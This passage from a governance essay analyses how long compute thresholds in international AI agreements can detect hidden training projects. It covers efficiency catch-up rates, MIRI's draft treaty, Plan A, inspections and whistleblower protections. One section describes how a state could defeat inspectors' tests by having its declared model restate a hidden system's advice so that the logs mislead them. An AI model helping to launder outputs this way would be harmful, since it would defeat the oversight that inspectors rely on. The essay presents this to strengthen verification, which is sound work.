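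That is nearly the rate at which the largest training runs have grown, 4.6× a year according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A floor that rises 2.5× a year can't keep up. (Both $g$ and $q$ should come from the same slope, because a lower slope raises both.)

This protection lasts only as long as the declared side keeps scaling. In Epoch AI's median projection, power and chip limits slow the growth of investment in the largest cluster from about 3× a year to 1.2× a year after 2030. If operations per dollar still improved 1.3× a year, training compute would grow about 1.6× a year, and a hidden stock growing 2.5× a year would gain on it.

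A cap on declared training compute has a similar effect. When Ho and colleagues compared successive models trained with about the same compute, capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, equivalent to about an 11× increase in compute. This is close to the 10× median they found for followers, so new methods help both sides about equally and only a rising floor closes the gap. In the example, closing it takes four years if the floor grows 2.5× a year and almost eight if it grows 1.6×. These dates are very rough because the estimates behind the median range from 0.1 to 1.6 units.

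### Whether distillation changes the date or the rate

A one-off distillation saving of a factor $d$ makes the date earlier by $\ln d / \ln g$ years, where $g$ is the annual catch-up rate. A twofold saving moves it by about four months at a catch-up rate of 10× and almost eight at 3×. This formula applies to a single change in access, such as inspectors taking home a large set of the model's reasoning transcripts. Training the student model then takes less compute, but the saving doesn't grow afterwards.

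If a project keeps access to improving teachers, the saving can grow each year and belongs in $g$. Published catch-up rates already include such access, so an analyst needs to adjust the rate only when access is about to change.

Suppose that better teacher models contribute a factor of 1.5 to a catch-up rate of 10×. If an agreement freezes all declared models, the rate drops to 6.7×, and $T$ in the example rises from 1.6 to 1.9 years. Nobody has measured that factor of 1.5, but a freeze would fairly clearly slow the follower. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source runs out as the gap closes, which is why a six-month lag takes a year to eliminate.

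### How uncertain the date is

At Ho's central catch-up rate of 10× a year, $T$ in the example is 1.6 years. At the ends of his 80 percent interval, it is 5.3 years (at 2× a year) and 0.9 years (at 50×). The interval for the date extends further on the late side, because a rate five times slower than the central one adds 3.7 years, while a rate five times faster removes only eight months.

Using other sources would narrow or shift the interval. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, which puts $T$ between 2.1 and 5.3 years.

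The rate also depends on the task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that developers reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. The attainable score kept rising steadily only in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a catch-up rate of 10× on every task, although a benchmark can't show much progress when models are near the maximum score. An analyst worried about a particular skill should measure $g$ on that skill if enough data exist.

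The other inputs are uncertain too. If $C$ and $F$ have bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, as Ho's interval for $g$ suggests for the rate, the probability that the threshold has failed by year $t$ has a simple form. Failure by year $t$ means that $\ln(C/(dF))$ is less than $t \ln g$, so

$$P(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{t\mu - n}{\sqrt{s^2 + t^2\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ is the central estimate of $\ln(C/(dF))$ and $s$ is its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation of $\ln g$ are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which Ho's interval puts at 2.30 and 1.26.

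The table assumes an 80 percent chance that $C$ is right to within a factor of 3, and the same chance that $F$ is right to within a factor of 10, which makes $s$ about 2.0. It again uses a target of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP with no distillation saving.

| Years elapsed | Central floor of 1,000 H100e | Central floor of 10,000 H100e | Central floor of 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 24% | 68% |
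| 1 | 28% | 65% | 91% |
| 2 | 61% | 84% | 96% |
| 3 | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 88% | 94% | 97% |

The percentages level off at 97 because the assumed distribution includes a 3 percent chance that the requirement doesn't fall. The widths for $C$ and $F$ are judgements, and the calculation treats errors in the inputs as independent.

With these assumptions, the floor $F$ is the largest source of error in forecasts up to about 1.6 years ahead, and the catch-up rate $g$ is the largest in longer forecasts. This is because an error in $g$ compounds, while errors in $C$ and $F$ stay the same size every year. The floor also determines whether the threshold works at all.

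### A test on GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, having trained it with about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI gives that version a capability score of 125.8. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored within half a point of that with $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about one-seventh of the compute. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131.0 with $9.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which 74 H100-equivalents could perform in a year.

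Phi-4 came out 1.75 years after GPT-4 and took 23 times less compute to train, a fall of about 6× a year. The table shows what someone using each catch-up rate would have predicted when GPT-4 came out.

| Catch-up rate | Least compute predicted for December 2024 (FLOP) | When $9.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP should have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | $6.2 \times 10^{24}$ | September 2027 |
| 3× | $3.1 \times 10^{24}$ | January 2026 |
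| 6× | $9.1 \times 10^{23}$ | December 2024 |
| 10× | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | July 2024 |
| 20× | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | March 2024 |
| 50× | $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ | December 2023 |

A forecaster who used 3× would have expected the compute requirement to fall to Phi-4's level 13 months later than it did, and late forecasts are the dangerous kind for an agreement. One who used 10× would have expected it about five months too early. The close match at 6× is weaker evidence of accuracy, because Ho and colleagues derived that central estimate partly from data on the same period. The 3× estimate is a fairer test because its data end in 2023, and it understated the rate of progress.

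Other comparisons give somewhat different rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, took about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and very likely exceeds GPT-4, because it outscored a model that does. By that comparison, the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell 4.7× a year. Scher's line for a score of 20 on a different index, which also begins with GPT-4, falls 9× a year. Another model, trained with less compute but with no published estimate, may also have matched GPT-4. If so, the true rate was higher.

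Phi-4 also benefited from a lot of text written by other models. Generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as Phi-4's pre-training, and counting it lowers the rate from 6× to 5× a year. A hidden project could have obtained such data too, but only from models that already existed.

The choice of starting score makes a much bigger difference. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.7. Ten months later, Microsoft's phi-3-medium scored 120.9 with $4.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If a score less than one point lower counts as a match, the compute requirement fell 52-fold in those ten months, or about 100× a year. The uncertainty interval for the March version alone runs from 121.4 to 133.4, so the data can't show which comparison is right. The test suggests that 2× a year is too slow for this level of capability, but it does little to separate 5× from 10×.

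### Extrapolating to very small runs

The lower the floor, the further the formula extrapolates beyond observed reductions in compute. Phi-4 matched GPT-4 with a 23-fold reduction, while the example needs a 40-fold one. A floor of 16 H100e needs a 2,500-fold reduction, and nobody has documented one that large for a recent model at a fixed level of capability. A rate measured on runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP may also be too fast for runs of $10^{23}$, because some of the largest savings grow with the size of the training run.

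A high yearly rate of efficiency gains also becomes less plausible over long periods. Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. He finds that hard to explain from changes in their algorithms, though better data could account for some of it.

Barnett describes a point at which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governing compute is no longer feasible. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, then by the formula, one H100 running for a year could match the example's model after 4.6 years. That requires a 40,000-fold fall in the compute needed, and very small models may never be strong general agents however well developers train them. The top row of the floor table is already doubtful, and a forecast for one chip has little support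 beyond the arithmetic.

### Sudden new methods

The formula spreads progress evenly over time, but large savings can arrive all at once. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a method that cuts the compute requirement tenfold takes a year off the remaining time. Early reasoning models cut the pre-training compute needed for some tasks by roughly that much. In the example, a method that cut the requirement 40-fold would make the threshold useless on the day a project adopted the method. Barnett considers a much more efficient approach to AI speculative, but warns that it could make training thresholds obsolete.

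An abrupt change in the pace of progress can make a forecast too low. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend as of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it underestimated progress over the following year. Looking back over the whole period, they estimate that the change most likely came in April 2024, when progress at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units per year.

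They also used simulated data to test how quickly analysts could notice such a change. Their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. A forecaster could learn of a sudden change fairly soon, but would need other evidence before trusting the signal. Public benchmarks also can't reveal a method known only to the hidden project.

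### Equal scores without equal ability

A hidden model could match a declared one on a general index but lag behind it at a particular task. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how large that lag could be. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed closed models by an average of four months on the general index, according to Epoch AI, but by six to seven months in cyber capability. If a hidden project followed the same pattern, a forecast based on the general index would be two or three months too early for cyber operations.

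That adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in $g$, but the gap could be larger for skills that benchmarks measure badly, such as running a long operation without supervision. The scores are also imprecise. The interval for GPT-4's score is 12 points wide, which is more than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models.

### Time beyond the falling requirement

$T$ is when a project could start a hidden run of the assumed length, so the model arrives later. In the example, a project that starts after 1.6 years and trains for a year finishes after 2.6 years. It could finish sooner by waiting for better methods and then training for less time. If the methods are fixed once training starts, the project finishes earliest with a run of $1/\ln g$ years, which is 11 months at 3×, five months at 10× and four months at 20×. At 10×, it would start after 2.0 years and finish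 after 2.4.

Experiments use some of the same chips as training. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, setting aside a fifth of the compute for experiments delays a project by about a month. A project that has to find its own methods and spends 80 to 90 percent of its compute on experiments would be delayed by 8 to 12 months. Waiting for a rival's methods to leak could add 6 to 12 months, and a failed run could add another five months.

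A project can do much of the other work, such as preparing data, installing chips and writing the training code, while it waits for the compute requirement to fall, so adding the full length of every task to $T$ would give a date that is too late. For the 1,000 H100e project, with efficiency improving 10× a year, a reasonable central estimate is about 2.5 years if it copies a known recipe and its first run succeeds, or 3 to 3.5 years if it has to wait for leaks. A project with 100,000 hidden H100e and a known recipe does not have to wait, and needs only about five months of training once its chips and data are ready.

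## Revising an agreement as compute reveals less

The forecast gives the parties a rough date after which compute monitoring will probably miss a rival system. They can respond by lowering the legal threshold, slowing the research that reduces the compute needed for training, building up so much monitored compute that a hidden project can't keep pace, or collecting evidence that doesn't depend on chips. Slower research reduces the catch-up rate and better evidence of any kind lowers the detection floor, but a lower legal threshold does neither by itself.

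### Lowering the threshold

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. The United States, China and the other parties would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data first. Smaller runs would need no permission. Each party would move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into a declared facility within 120 days and update its register of these clusters every 90 days.

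A tighter limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from running them but can still try to prevent large modifications.

MIRI says in a separate post that it would rather limit capabilities directly. But developers can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, which may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so MIRI chose a compute limit a little below some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI meant the margin to cover efficiency gains during the one or two years it expected to pass before an agreement took effect.

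The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the limit by accident.

These figures would go out of date quickly. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, a model that took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train at the start could be matched with $10^{22}$ FLOP two years later. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train the matching model in a week without telling inspectors. At 3× a year, training it at that point would take them 81 days. To keep preventing undeclared training of models this capable, the parties would have to shrink the permitted cluster as fast as the training limit. The permitted cluster would fall from 16 H100s to one after 2.5 years at 3×, or after 14 months at 10×.

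MIRI concedes that governments probably can't monitor 16-H100 clusters reliably. In the commentary on its agreement, it says data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but it is unsure about those with 1,000 and expects serious difficulty below 100. A commenter on the post argued that if $10^{20}$ FLOP (about 27 hours on one H100) were enough for superintelligence, no government could realistically enforce a limit that low, so a plan shouldn't rely on one.

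That objection already applies at $10^{24}$ for a hidden state project, because a state that can hide 100,000 H100e for a year can do over a thousand times that much training. A lower limit would still have some value. Any large run that inspectors found would clearly be a violation, and companies that can't train large models would discover fewer methods for a hidden project to copy.

The ban would be a heavy restriction. It would rule out new models above $10^{24}$ FLOP, except for exempted uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025.

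Changing the limit could also be difficult. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A government with a hidden project would have a strong reason to refuse.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Current laws set much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both laws impose safety duties on developers but do not ban training. A reader of MIRI's post warned that politicians might dismiss a ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP because neither law treats models of that size as especially risky.

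A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers use more compute. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make that threshold hard for regulators to use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above $10^{26}$ (90 percent intervals). It also considers a relative threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In its median forecast, only 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this threshold from 2025 to 2028.

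Inspectors could keep up with 16 models a year much more easily than with hundreds. But a threshold set relative to the largest training run rises while the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. If the largest run grows 5× a year and the catch-up rate is 10×, the threshold rises 25-fold in two years while the compute needed falls 100-fold. One very large run could also exempt most good models. If OpenAI did the $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP run that its Abilene site could support, the threshold would jump to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, five times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

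A relative threshold can determine which declared models get the most thorough inspection, but the limit on undeclared runs should be an absolute number that the parties can lower. The AI Act already lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

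### Slowing efficiency research

Slower research keeps a threshold useful for longer. In the earlier example, with a target of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and a floor of 1,000 H100e for a year, the threshold lasts 1.6 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year. Halving the speed of research reduces the yearly gain to about 3.2× and doubles that time to 3.2 years. At 1.3× a year, the threshold would last about 14 years.

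MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training across many small sites, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

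Scher and his co-authors think restricting research is necessary, though they say they are not excited about it. They argue that even if the compute needed falls 3× a year, any monitoring that isn't draconian would work for only a few years. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at that rate.

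To check compliance, inspectors would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track where they work now. American and Chinese auditors would work inside organisations whose permitted research is hard to distinguish from banned research. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so inspectors might be able to track many of the critical staff. Inspectors would also check training runs. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in a developer's code would suggest that somebody had done restricted research.

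These checks would work worst on small projects. MIRI accepts that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an alternative to current methods without being noticed. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state might also keep inspectors out of a classified programme even if it was doing nothing wrong, and its rival would have no way to know that the programme was innocent.

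The problem gets harder when AI systems do the research. When MIRI drafted its agreement in 2025, existing models did not obviously contribute much to AI research. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. As that share grows, inspectors learn less from interviewing people. They would have to check what trained models are working on, which MIRI considers much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

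Regulators may also be too slow. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics tell an American agency that the company's model seems smarter, and the agency starts talks with the Indian regulators. By the time the talks make any progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and trusted them more to control physical objects such as chips and factories. Halving the rate of progress would still add 1.6 years in the example.

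People in the same discussion disagreed about publication. One commenter wanted security clearances for advanced AI research and criminal penalties for sharing it, arguing that the field had advanced mainly because laboratories shared discoveries such as the transformer. The AI Futures Project replied that such rules would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method and either could use it in secret. That seems a serious weakness in an agreement between them, because secrecy would keep the method from small groups but not from the two governments, which are the parties most able to hide a project.

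### Keeping a compute lead

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, relies on computing power that the parties can monitor. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would first locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They would then let the stock of monitored chips grow, and get most improvements in AI from larger training runs while holding back new algorithms.

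Methods spread more easily than chips. If researchers publish a more efficient algorithm, a hidden project can use it immediately, but it gains nothing from a data centre that its rivals are watching. If a state hides 1.5 million H100e, the plan's median estimate, and the world's stock then grows a hundredfold from 200 million, the hidden share falls from 0.75 percent to 0.0075 percent. Regulators would also steer companies towards methods that are hard to copy, such as those that work only at large scale, depend on specially designed chips or need huge libraries of training tasks.

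Under the plan, companies would have to publish their research so that other countries could spot a dangerous method and push for a ban. Publication would also reduce the reward for discovering one first. But according to a podcast host who interviewed him, one of the plan's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown in research will have to come from regulation.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and some of the plan, expects deals between distrustful rivals to become impossible once a university's hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. The plan therefore tries to achieve its aims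 before then.

A hidden project that is far behind can still reach a level of capability that is dangerous no matter who leads. A large lead also gives the project better models to distil from, if it can get their outputs.

The plan also has no agreed procedure for deciding which methods to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, American regulators disagree, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without rules for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than none, and invited better proposals.

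Tom Davidson objects that the extra compute becomes dangerous if the deal collapses. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares it to flammable structures built to study a fire. Compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A company or state could also start using all the methods regulators had banned.

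Plan A addresses this by making each country vulnerable to the other. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy its data centres.

Davidson doubts this would work. Even a few days' delay in detecting a violation might be fatal, and the cheating country could copy its model's weights elsewhere before losing the data centres. He worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, both would lose their compute, and China might still be behind. The critic of Plan A's decision procedure adds that radar can show a missile launch, whereas evidence of an AI violation might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

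Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite plan, in which governments ban new compute and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, the parties would have less hardware for a race. They could also add compute later if they changed their minds, whereas after Plan A they would have to destroy valuable data centres. But he thinks improving AI through software is probably less safe, because developers might build models whose reasoning people can't read. He also accepts that better methods would leak to hidden projects. Stronger security or software that runs badly on a hidden project's chips could reduce the leaks.

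Those leaks are a serious drawback for detecting an undeclared system. With compute frozen and methods improving 10× a year for everyone, a hidden project with a hundredth of the leader's compute stays only two years behind. It can also reach any given level of capability sooner than it could under Plan A. If governments can restrain algorithmic progress, Plan A is therefore better for dealing with a secret project, though Davidson's plan is better if the agreement collapses.

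In the AI Futures Project discussion, the commenter who distrusted regulators proposed going further and destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken deal would not start an immediate race. The group called the idea plausibly as good as Plan A. It worried that 100,000 hidden chips, which would hardly matter among Plan A's huge data centres, could give a state a real advantage after everyone else had destroyed theirs. The commenter replied that most chips probably fail after about five years and the hidden project couldn't replace them.

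### Evidence that doesn't depend on chips

As hidden projects need less compute, inspectors depend more on people who know about them. Under MIRI's draft agreement, governments could not punish whistleblowers or enforce confidentiality contracts against them, and would offer asylum to them and their families. MIRI also considers payments to whistleblowers, but notes that a government might see these as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

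Written protections may do little in a state that punishes leaks severely. Interviews have a similar weakness, because the draft lets a researcher's home government oversee them to prevent misconduct, and someone who knows about a secret project is unlikely to mention it in front of officials. Inspectors could interview researchers abroad, but a state would probably not let the most important ones travel.

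A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and inspectors could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The draft allows 20 such inspections a year in each country. That could be enough to follow up good leads, but it is far too few for a random search, which might take 6,700 visits a year to catch a project with 2,000 chips. The main flaw is that the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Giving each side a fixed number of inspections that the other can't refuse would fix this, though it would expose some military secrets.

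Inspectors could also look for signs that a state's decisions come from a system other than the one it declared. For example, a state might carry out a cyber operation using a flaw that its declared model can't find, even with ten times its usual reasoning budget. Or officials might credit the declared model with a plan when its logs show that it never worked on the problem. Either would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove much, because human experts or a downloaded open-weight model might have done the work.

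There seems to be little published research on such tests, and a careful state could defeat the simplest ones. Its officials could paste the hidden system's advice into a prompt and have the declared model restate it. The logs would then show the declared model giving the advice. To detect this, inspectors would have to read the prompts, which a government is unlikely to allow for its most sensitive decisions. These tests are probably more useful for choosing where to inspect than for ruling out a hidden system.

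### Why efficiency gains are almost impossible to reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover from each. He rates four as reversible, including a state's refusal to accept inspections, and six as difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips. He rates the other five, including continued algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse.

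A government can change its mind about inspections or spend years hunting for missing chips, but it can't recall every copy of a paper or program that describes a method, or make researchers forget it. Barnett therefore distinguishes the failure of research restrictions, which he rates as difficult to reverse, from the progress made in the meantime. Governments might restore the restrictions, but the compute requirement would stay at its new, lower level.

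Delaying a slowdown makes it less effective for the same reason. In the example, halving the speed of research from the start makes the threshold last 3.2 years. If the parties wait a year first, the compute requirement has already fallen tenfold and the threshold lasts only 2.2 years in total.

Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, because researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities before training it. He recommends acting early on measures that cost relatively little. For example, new chips could work only while securely reporting their location, and small customers could rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These measures would limit how many chips go missing, though they wouldn't slow algorithmic progress.

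### When to review the agreement

The earlier probability model gives a rough idea of how often to review the threshold. For the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP target and a central floor of 1,000 H100e, the chance that the threshold has failed rises from 3 percent at the start to about 11 percent after six months and 28 percent after a year, so annual reviews would leave a long gap between checks. If the compute requirement falls 10× a year, it falls about threefold in six months, which is about the smallest change that analysts could reliably distinguish from errors in their compute estimates.

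| Interval | What the parties check | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Chip registers, physical counts, and the smallest known run to reach the target | Where inspectors go next |
| Six months | The catch-up rate, the detection floor and the chance of failure | The threshold and the largest unmonitored cluster |
| One year | How many practice clusters inspectors can find when their own side hides them | How much the agreement relies on compute |

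The 90-day interval matches the updates to chip registers in MIRI's draft. The threshold could fall threefold at each six-month review unless both parties agreed to keep it, so that one party couldn't block every revision. Once the threshold was too low for inspectors to enforce, further cuts would add little, and the parties should put their effort into research limits and human sources.

New measures also need time to take effect. MIRI cites an estimate that chip-based controls robust enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop. In the example, the threshold lasts only 1.6 years, so work on those controls would have to begin before the agreement did. If a state can hide 100,000 H100e, the threshold fails on the first day, so the parties should agree on other evidence before they sign.

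Some events should trigger a review within weeks:

- A developer reaches the target with less than a third of the compute that the forecast predicted.
- A monitored training run produces a much better model than approved methods should allow, which suggests that someone has found a new one.
- A physical count of chips falls well short of the register, or inspectors find an undeclared cluster.
- Someone trains a strong model across many small sites that inspectors don't monitor.
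- AI systems begin to do most AI research, or research speeds up sharply for any other reason.
- Someone publishes or steals the weights of a model near the dangerous level.
- A party stops interviews, refuses access to a site or punishes a whistleblower.

Some of these alarms will be false, as they often were when Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting faster progress. An alarm should therefore prompt an investigation and perhaps a temporary cut in the threshold, as MIRI's 30-day emergency rule allows, but not count as proof of cheating.
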